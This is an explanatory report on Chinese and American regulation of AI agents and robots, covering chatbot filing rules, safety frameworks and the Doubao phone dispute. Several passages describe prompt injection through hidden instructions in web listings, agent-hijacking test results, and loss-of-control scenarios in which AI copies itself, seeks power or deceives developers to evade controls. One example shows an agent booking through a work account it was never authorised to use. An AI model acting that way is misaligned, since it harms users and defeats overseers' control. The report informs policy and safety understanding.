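# Chinese and American policy on AI agents and robots

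## AI agents, embodied AI and the bodies that regulate them

Companies in China and the United States, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, now sell AI that can take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is software that can do tasks for its user, such as booking a ticket, sending an email or paying a bill. Embodied AI runs inside machines such as humanoid robots and self-driving cars. China requires providers of many AI services to submit them to the authorities before public launch, and it also sets targets for how widely people should use them. The US federal government mostly asks developers to cooperate voluntarily, while some American states impose their own duties.

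### From chatbot to agent to robot

Suppose a woman in Beijing wants to spend a weekend in Xi'an. She describes the trip to a chatbot, which replies with text listing some trains, some hotels and a rough budget. She then has to open the railway app herself, check that the train exists, type in her identity number and pay.

An agent takes the same request and is given access to her phone and payment account. It splits the goal into steps, opens the railway app, reads the available seats off the screen, fills in her details and pays, then checks the confirmation page to make sure the payment went through. If the train has sold out, it makes a new plan and tries again. Engineers describe this as a loop of sensing, planning and acting, in which the result of each action informs the next plan. The language model may be the same one that runs the chatbot, but the developer has added tools, a memory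 of the steps so far, and permission to use the tools without asking her every time.

That permission makes mistakes more serious. A chatbot that confuses Friday with Saturday writes a wrong sentence, which she may well catch, but an agent that makes the same mistake buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. An agent also reads pages that strangers wrote, so a dishonest hotel can plant text in its listing to steer any agent that opens it.

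China has had an official definition of an AI agent since May 2026, when three authorities issued a policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, an agent is an intelligent system capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, found two families of Chinese terms for agents in use. *Daili* means a proxy, someone who acts on another's behalf, while *zhinengti* means an intelligent entity and stresses independence. The Implementation Opinions use *zhinengti*, as the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism shows.

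That definition can include robots, and the document's opening lines refer to agents merging with the physical world as well as with cyberspace. A robot runs the same loop through cameras, touch sensors and motors. A hotel robot carrying the traveller's suitcase to her room has to locate the lift, plan a path, move, and notice if a child steps in front of it. Some safeguards that work for software don't work for robots, because nobody can reverse a collision the way a bank can reverse a payment, and a person may have only a fraction of a second to step in.

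### Rogue agents, loss of control and the word *anquan*

In American debate, a rogue agent is one that takes harmful actions its developer or user did not authorise. The travel agent would qualify if the woman told it to find a cheap fare and it logged into her work account and booked at her employer's corporate rate. She would still have full control of it, because she could cancel the booking, change the password and delete the app. Loss of control is more serious, and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, for instance because it has copied itself to a computer they cannot reach.

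Chinese officials use "loss of control" (*shikong*) loosely. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" as three risks of agents' autonomy and high-level permissions. It discusses phone assistants and cloud-based agents, so the phrase must cover fairly ordinary misbehaviour. Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University give the term more weight in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), where they place loss of control over advanced systems among the dangers that no country can handle alone.

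Experts disagree about how seriously to take the extreme version. According to Geopolitechs, many American experts fear agents that evade their resource limits and acquire more, while many Chinese experts think such stories assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". In the Chinese view, people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can switch it off. The main question is whether those caps would hold against a very capable system. Geopolitechs names none of the experts, though, and opinion doesn't divide so neatly by country. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, which argued that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

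Translation adds a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* explains safety as protection from accidental harm. Sheehan observes that in practice *anquan* ranges from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content. China's first AI regulations required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A reader who saw only "safety evaluation" in English might not realize this was the purpose.

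"Controllable" also needs careful reading. For years Chinese leaders repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan reads the context as national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, which is different from an operator's control over a machine.

### Who does what in China

The Communist Party's Central Committee and its Politburo set the direction, the State Council (the executive branch) turns it into programmes, and ministries work out the details. The policy on agents followed this order. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should speed up its AI laws, standards and ethical norms, and build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In August the State Council issued AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through almost every industry. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, one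 of its targets is for agents, new smart devices and similar applications to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027. The Implementation Opinions followed in May 2026 to carry out AI Plus. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) names the three issuing bodies, each with a different job.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and data. It runs the filing procedure, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The CAC is also a Party organ, serving under another name as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This background helps explain why the CAC's first AI rules were about content.

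The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and coordinates investment and computing infrastructure. Asia Society notes that it is not primarily a technical agency. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, sits under the NDRC and is responsible for building a national data market. This requires opening up the data that large technology firms hold privately, and the firms have reportedly resisted even early attempts to list it.

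The third issuer, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), handles industrial policy and technical standards and leads on robots, though it rarely works alone. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) lists eight authoring bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC, the National Data Administration and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). SASAC supervises state-owned enterprises on the government's behalf. Although it does not license AI products, it can help create demand for agents and robots, which a regulator cannot do, because the companies it supervises are large potential buyers.

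National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), the main cybersecurity standards body, provides technical guidance. It wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, with the national computer emergency team and under CAC guidance. Asia Society calls the second version, from September 2025, the closest thing China has to an official list of the most serious AI risks.

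The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service and is concerned with espionage and threats to the state. In September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister, Chen Yixin, had called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks in general. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, has the separate role of enforcing network security rules inside companies.

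Despite having all these bodies, China has no single agency that both tests the most advanced models and has the power to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutes, though foreigners sometimes mistake it for such an agency. It does not evaluate models itself, but several of its members do.

### How binding a Chinese document is

Chinese AI policy documents have many kinds of titles, which are a poor guide to their legal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the ranking of formal legislation. The documents in the lower rows of the table fall outside that ranking.

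| Kind of document | Issuer | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over all the kinds below |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; prevails over ministries' rules |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, within limits that higher law sets |
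| Opinions | State Council, ministries | Set goals and tasks for officials; no new legal duty on their own |
| Standard | Standards bodies | Voluntary, unless the state makes it mandatory |
| Guidance framework | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Advice |

Chinese laws are slow to pass because a bill normally goes through three readings in the Standing Committee, with at least 30 days for public comment. China has little legislation on AI so far. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, and a third group of legal scholars has now drafted a model AI law. But when the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, it said in its announcement that China had not yet enacted a dedicated AI statute. Judges have to work from the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and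 other existing statutes.

Most of the binding detail is in departmental rules. Under Article 91 of China's Legislation Law, a ministry may not use these rules to add to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds to do so. Where a subject falls to several ministries, as agents plainly do, they must write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

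The Legislation Law's hierarchy does not include "opinions". They belong to a broad class of normative documents that Chinese law does not formally recognise as a source of law, according to Yang's (2017) briefing for the law firm Reed Smith. If a ministry cannot create a new duty by formal rule without higher authority, it can hardly do so by opinion. The wording of the Implementation Opinions fits this reading. Authorities are to apply filing, testing and product recalls to agents in sensitive sectors "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the legal force of these measures has to come from those other texts.

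The Law Library of Congress (2014) advises researchers to consider who issued a document as well as its title, and the court's guidance is an example of why. It is also titled "Opinions", but the highest court issued it to tell judges how to assign liability, so it will affect a company in a lawsuit much sooner than a ministry's opinions on industrial development.

Standards and frameworks have the least legal force, but companies still read them closely. DigiChina calls standards a form of soft law, generally non-binding unless specified, but useful to businesses trying to work out where regulation is heading. The state can also make standards mandatory, and the Implementation Opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. TC260's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 are not presented as mandatory. The World Internet Conference (2026)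 relayed an official description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

### The American system

In the United States, a binding federal duty on a private company must rest on a statute from Congress. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but the order directs federal agencies and can apply to companies only through powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. The next president can revoke it.

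The order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI sets up a classified process, led by national security agencies, to measure how well the strongest models can carry out cyberattacks and to decide which count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of those models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they may decline. A commentary in Caixin Global contrasts China's approach with US federal policy, which relies on voluntary cooperation and avoids mandatory filing, licensing and approval before release.

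The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the deepest testing expertise in the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CAISI does not license models and cannot block their release, and its political position is weak. According to Asia Society, the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

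Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both Beijing and Washington between those who understand the models and those who can give orders. This diagnosis is persuasive for diplomacy, where each side needs a counterpart to talk to, but it fits domestic regulation less well. The CAC may lack a first-rate laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but AI services must pass its checks before launch, and no US federal agency has a general equivalent of that power. Washington's binding powers come from older statutes written for other purposes. The Commerce Department, for example, has used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

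The states fill part of the gap. Caixin Global notes that many of them regulate chatbots to protect minors or mental health, and that California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to maintain binding safety frameworks. The Trump administration wants to limit such laws, but an executive order cannot override them on its own. Congress can override state law by statute, and courts decide whether it has done so.

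American courts also decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers and who pays when a product causes harm, and they do it case by case, after someone sues. China gives much of this work to bodies other than courts. Under the Legislation Law, the Standing Committee interprets statutes, and the State Council can change or annul a ministry's rule that it finds inappropriate. A company that objects to a State Council regulation can recommend in writing that the Standing Committee's staff review it.

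Companies' own safety policies are the last layer of the American system and, for the most advanced models, often the most detailed. Each policy lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the results that would count as a warning, and the safeguards the developer would then add. The developer can change its policy, but it has less freedom to do so where a state requires a safety framework, because breaking a public commitment can then be illegal.

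## Chinese and American AI rules before agents, up to the end of 2025

China's first three binding national rules on algorithms and AI all grew out of official worry about what people read and watch online. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the earliest, on recommendation algorithms, to 2017, when the Communist Party moved against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance's news apps let an algorithm choose the stories in each reader's feed, which Party officials saw as a threat to their ability to set the agenda. The rule took effect on 1 March 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to match government priorities. Officials addressed other grievances as the draft moved through the ministries. The rule protects workers because journalists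 and academics had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers. It also limits price discrimination and lets users switch recommendations off.

The second rule grew out of a craze for face-swap videos, which drew regulators' attention to deepfakes (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Between 2017 and 2020, regulators issued stopgap measures for particular applications while analysts studied broader options. Tencent, another large technology company, popularised the term "deep synthesis" to replace the politically toxic "deepfake", and the rule's title uses the new term. Regulators finished the deep-synthesis rule in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It requires a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names, and platforms must prompt them to get consent from anyone whose personal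 information they edit.

The CAC decided that a rule written for deepfakes was inadequate for chatbots. Its draft of April 2023 required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model can guarantee. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 required providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted services not offered to the public. They kept the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values".

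All three rules created filing duties for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", a phrase from a 2018 rule on forums, blogs and chat rooms. Whether a service must file therefore depends on its possible influence on the public, regardless of what else it can do. Sheehan describes the algorithm registry, which the 2022 rule created, as reusable scaffolding for later regulation. When chatbots arrived, the CAC reused the registry and kept the 2018 focus on public influence.

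### Filing a chatbot, step by step

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for companies in China that want to open their own chatbots to the public. A company must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of how China's AI filings work in practice. It draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers called the algorithm filing largely a formality. The company enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment into an online system, and the 2022 rule lets it do so up to ten working days after launch. The generative AI filing is much harder and comes before launch.

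The company prepares for it by checking its training data. The method comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Staff sample each source of data, and the company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent of those items must be clean.

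The company then tests the model itself. It writes three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws samples from them.

| Questions in the bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all the listed safety risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of those risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
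| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The company must write at least 50 questions on each of these 17. The other 14, which include privacy violations, copyright infringement and unfair competition, need only 20 each.

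The bank of questions that the model should answer keeps a company from passing by training its chatbot to decline anything about politics. The questions have to cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses too many of them fails, so the chatbot must, in effect, be able to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way.

Next, the company sends the authorities its test questions, a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules and its list of blocked keywords. It also creates accounts so that provincial officials, or perhaps contractors working for them, can test the model before launch. Bit Wise found no official description of what these testers look for, but everyone interviewed agreed that content matters most. If the testers are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for many rounds.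 One lawyer pointed out that companies can get stuck at this stage but are never really failed. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list, and officials stay in touch with the company afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Bit Wise quotes both sides. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many firms only had to register their assessments. Sheehan argued that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied, which made the system close to a licensing regime. For public chatbots, the evidence from the interviews favours Sheehan's view, because an official who can test a product before launch and keep it offline has the power of a licensing authority.

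The system has still let many products through. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 filed services at the end of 2024. The total reached 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had registered with a local CAC office, a lighter process open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. The government does not publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

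### What the filing tests miss when a system acts

If the agent booking the Beijing traveller's weekend in Xi'an buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day and reports this, its answer counts as safe under the standard because it contains no subversion, discrimination or defamation. The standard's requirements do not cover which tools a model may use, when it must ask the user before paying, or how to undo its actions.

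A few clauses in the standard come closer to covering agents. Providers must watch for injection attacks, including hidden instructions like those a dishonest hotel might put in its listing. But the assessor checks this by reading the company's documents and logs rather than by testing the system with attacks. Services used for "automatic control" or financial information need protection suited to the risk, but the standard leaves the details to the provider.

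A pass mark based on single answers also would not show how reliably an agent completes a whole task. A chatbot's bad answer to one question usually doesn't make its next answer worse, while an agent's mistakes accumulate over a task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step booking without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time.

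The criteria for filing are another weakness. An agent that pays invoices inside a company may have no influence on public opinion and so never need to file. A consumer agent built on a filed model could plausibly use the lighter local registration, even though the tools and permissions its developer added make it riskier than the underlying chatbot.

In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but it did not specify a test for these behaviours. The requirements of the 2025 national standard include no such clause. By then TC260 was addressing the subject in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

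### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The idea had reached higher levels of the Chinese system over several years. Sheehan finds the first hint of it in policy in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023. In July 2024 a plenum of Party leaders, held to set economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because they placed the call beside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Later official explanations were less clear, and one was mainly about jobs, privacy and international norms.

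Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* followed in September 2024. It contains one sentence on AI becoming uncontrollable, at the end of a list of ethical risks. The sentence describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". In response, the framework recommends efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls would help if a hospital's diagnostic software broke down, but would do little about a model that had already copied itself to a computer elsewhere.

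In version 1.0, TC260 also suggested that the authorities register AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, though it did not propose a number. It asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and to be ready to switch quickly to manual methods. Agents do not appear in the text.

By September 2025, when version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out, AI had advanced faster than the drafters expected. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface gives two reasons for the update: the arrival of strong reasoning models and the spread of small, capable open-source ones. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds a third, the evolution of large models into agents, but this is the newsletter's own commentary, not part of the official announcement.

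Version 2.0 adds that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, but otherwise lists almost the same dangers as before, namely that AI could acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The changes in how it proposes to respond are more important. Preventing loss of control became one of the document's governing principles, and an appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control at the top. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its demand that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

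A circuit breaker works only if someone notices the problem in time and can still shut the system off. Open models make this harder, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines. Version 2.0 discusses open models at length, and Sheehan and Singer consider this discussion the first authoritative Chinese treatment of their risks. It focuses on criminals training malicious models and on flaws spreading from one model to the many built on it. It proposes a stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

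Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels from low to "extremely serious". A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Such a scale could grade an agent with access to a bank account more strictly than a chatbot running on the same model, which the filing test cannot do. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for the grading.

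Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Some evidence supports this. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards it needed, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. But the labelling standards concern content, where the CAC already had a rule and years of practice. Sheehan and Singer also observe that control of politically sensitive material has driven all the binding regulation so far, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. The passages on loss of control were still only advice at the end of 2025.

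### AI Plus and its 70 percent target

Beijing's emphasis on development is clearest in AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025, three weeks before version 2.0. The programme aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It targets adoption of more than 70 percent for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is meant to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

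An intelligent terminal is a device with AI built in. The State Council's examples include phones, computers, connected cars, home appliances, wearable devices and robots, for which the ministries have separate policies. The council wants terminals and agents widely used in software, finance, law, transport, logistics and commerce. AI Plus was one of the first top-level Chinese documents to treat agents as a distinct product, and it promoted their use. Its short passage on safety covers opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

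The target binds officials but places no duty on companies. The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordination and told local governments and ministries to carry out the programme in ways that suited them. These bodies can speed up adoption by spending money, running pilot projects and buying products themselves.

The State Council's document gives no formula for measuring adoption and no starting figure, and it does not specify whether the 70 percent refers to people, households, companies or devices. It also combines terminals and agents in a single number. Someone who buys a new phone with an AI assistant but never uses the assistant might count, and so might a firm that runs one agent in its accounts department.

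The Chinese word for adoption in the target, *pujilü*, may indicate what the target measures, because official statisticians use it for the share of the population that is online. They have also applied it to generative AI. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million users in December 2025, an adoption rate of just over 42 percent. To get that rate, the Center must have divided by the whole population of about 1.4 billion.

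If AI Plus measured use the same way, 70 percent would mean roughly 980 million people. The rate for generative AI rose by about 25 percentage points in 2025, so another such rise would bring the country close to the target. But the Center counted people who use generative AI of any kind, mostly to get text and pictures, and no official has said that its figure measures progress on AI Plus. A count of only the people who let an agent act for them would have started far lower. The loose definition makes the target easier to reach, but it also makes reaching it weak evidence of how many agents are in use.

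### The American measures, 2023 to 2025

American federal policy, by contrast, started with what the most powerful models might be able to do. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports from companies training "dual-use foundation models". Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, this meant any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

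The order contained no rules for agents, but its definition of a dual-use model covered three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last resembles the Chinese idea of loss of control, and the order attached a legal duty to it a year before TC260 wrote version 1.0. The duty was light, since a company that reported worrying results could still release the model.

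President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to review everything done under the old order and write an action plan. The replacement placed no requirements on developers. Chinese departmental rules can also change quickly, but the CAC's filing system has survived several rounds of adjustment because the same agency has run it throughout.

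The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up, survived and became CAISI in June 2025. In January 2025 its staff had published tests of "agent hijacking", the same technique of planting hidden instructions where an agent will read them. The best existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of attempts against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and new attacks devised for the study raised this to 81 percent. The Chinese filing standard included no test of this kind, and the United States did not require developers to take one.

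The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 steps for federal agencies. Its only real condition for developers applied to those seeking federal contracts, whose language models had to be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The US government was thus also trying to influence model output, but through its purchasing, while China used a filing requirement. The plan asked CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and it proposed research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. It also aimed to speed up adoption, including through regulatory sandboxes (trial zones with relaxed rules), but it set no numerical target like the one in AI Plus. No section dealt with agents, but one on manufacturing included robots.

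California brought back binding duties for AI developers in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to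 $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers the most dangerous behaviour of agents better than any other measure of the period, though it has no separate category for them. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also includes a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At the end of 2025, China had comparable language only in guidance.

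The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that empties one customer's bank account falls far below it. American law left that case to older rules on contracts, fraud and consumer protection. Some of these rules partly covered the problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no person reviewed the deal. Its drafters had simple automated ordering systems in mind, and the act sets no safety requirements for the software.

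The Trump administration regarded state laws like California's as an obstacle. Its allies in Congress had tried to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. On 11 December the president issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft statute to override state rules, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects. The order placed no duties on developers and did not address agents.

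Days after the president's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. SB 53 still took effect on schedule, on 1 January 2026.

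## Consumer agents spread in China, December 2025 to April 2026

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance launched a phone with an agent that could operate other companies' apps. ByteDance had developed the phone, the Nubia M153, with the manufacturer ZTE, and the agent ran on ByteDance's language model, Doubao. In the official demonstration, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025), the agent compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. It could work inside Taobao, JD.com and Trip.com. The first 30,000 phones cost 3,499 yuan (about $500) each and sold out within a day, according to Xiong's *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal*, and resellers soon asked more than twice that price.

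That is a small number of phones for China. The assistants of the six largest phone makers already had 535 million users in September 2025, and the Doubao chatbot had 172 million monthly users, according to Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks with Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). But those assistants could not act as freely inside other companies' apps, and within two days the owners of those apps began to react.

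### The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

Software normally uses another company's app through an application programming interface (API), an official channel that the app's owner opens and can close. The Doubao assistant instead read the screen and tapped it. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) traces this ability to an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which ByteDance could get only through its partnership with ZTE. The permission made the assistant's taps indistinguishable from a person's. Samsung's Galaxy S26, which Chinese media compared to the Doubao phone, relies mainly on APIs that app owners have agreed to open.

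On the evening of 2 December, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, began logging out users of the new phone. They saw an error message about "an abnormality in the login environment", as Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank also blocked the assistant. By 6 December, several Alibaba apps, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, were reportedly refusing logins from the phone, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). Tencent denied singling the phone out.

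ByteDance gave way quickly. It disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, then limited what it could do in finance, rewards schemes and games.

Regulators took no public action. Media reports claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over security and competition, but a source familiar with the matter called this untrue, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Industry contacts in Beijing told Sacks that officials were watching how people used the phone before deciding how to intervene. No rule stopped other manufacturers from granting the same permission, but most of those ByteDance approached declined to give such deep access.

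### Why a phone agent is hard to secure

Suppose the Beijing traveller's agent, which can see everything on her screen, opens the dishonest hotel's listing. The listing contains a hidden instruction for any agent to copy the guest's recent messages into the booking form. A language model processes her request and the hotel's text together, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish her instructions from a stranger's. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, it copies her messages into the form and submits it. The login and taps look normal because the agent has used only permissions that she gave it.

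The attack needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) quotes a researcher who called this combination a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but it would also keep the agent from doing much of its work. An agent has to read strangers' pages to compare hotels, and it has to send information out to book a room. If the agent can also make payments, a hidden instruction can cost the user money directly.

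Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, recommends standards under which an agent would recognise a risky action, such as a money transfer, and hand control back to the user. This would help protect payments, but it would do less to protect the traveller's messages, which the agent might leak while filling in a form that looks harmless.

Agents can also expose private data without an attack. In a widely shared video, a Doubao phone user found their bank balance on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step of a complex task, and that ByteDance neither stores these images nor trains on them. Even if that is right, the balance had evidently left the phone, and users had no simple way to know when this would happen.

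Other phones had related weaknesses. Sacks describes a Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute study of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents read the whole screen and tapped it without notifying the user, using accessibility services meant to help disabled people operate a phone. They could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the access off when a task ended, but others left it on after hailing a taxi.

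### Qwen, WeChat and the OpenClaw craze

Alibaba had an easier route. It could connect its Qwen assistant to its own shopping, payment and food delivery services, so it did not have to imitate a customer's taps on a rival's app. In January 2026, as part of its New Year marketing, it let people shop and order food through Qwen. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a move from selling dialogue to providing services in the real world.

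OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, gave Tencent its opportunity. Users install it on a computer, connect it to a language model and give it instructions through a messaging app. It can sort email, edit files or check a user in for a flight. Chinese users called it the lobster, after its logo, and spoke of "raising" one.

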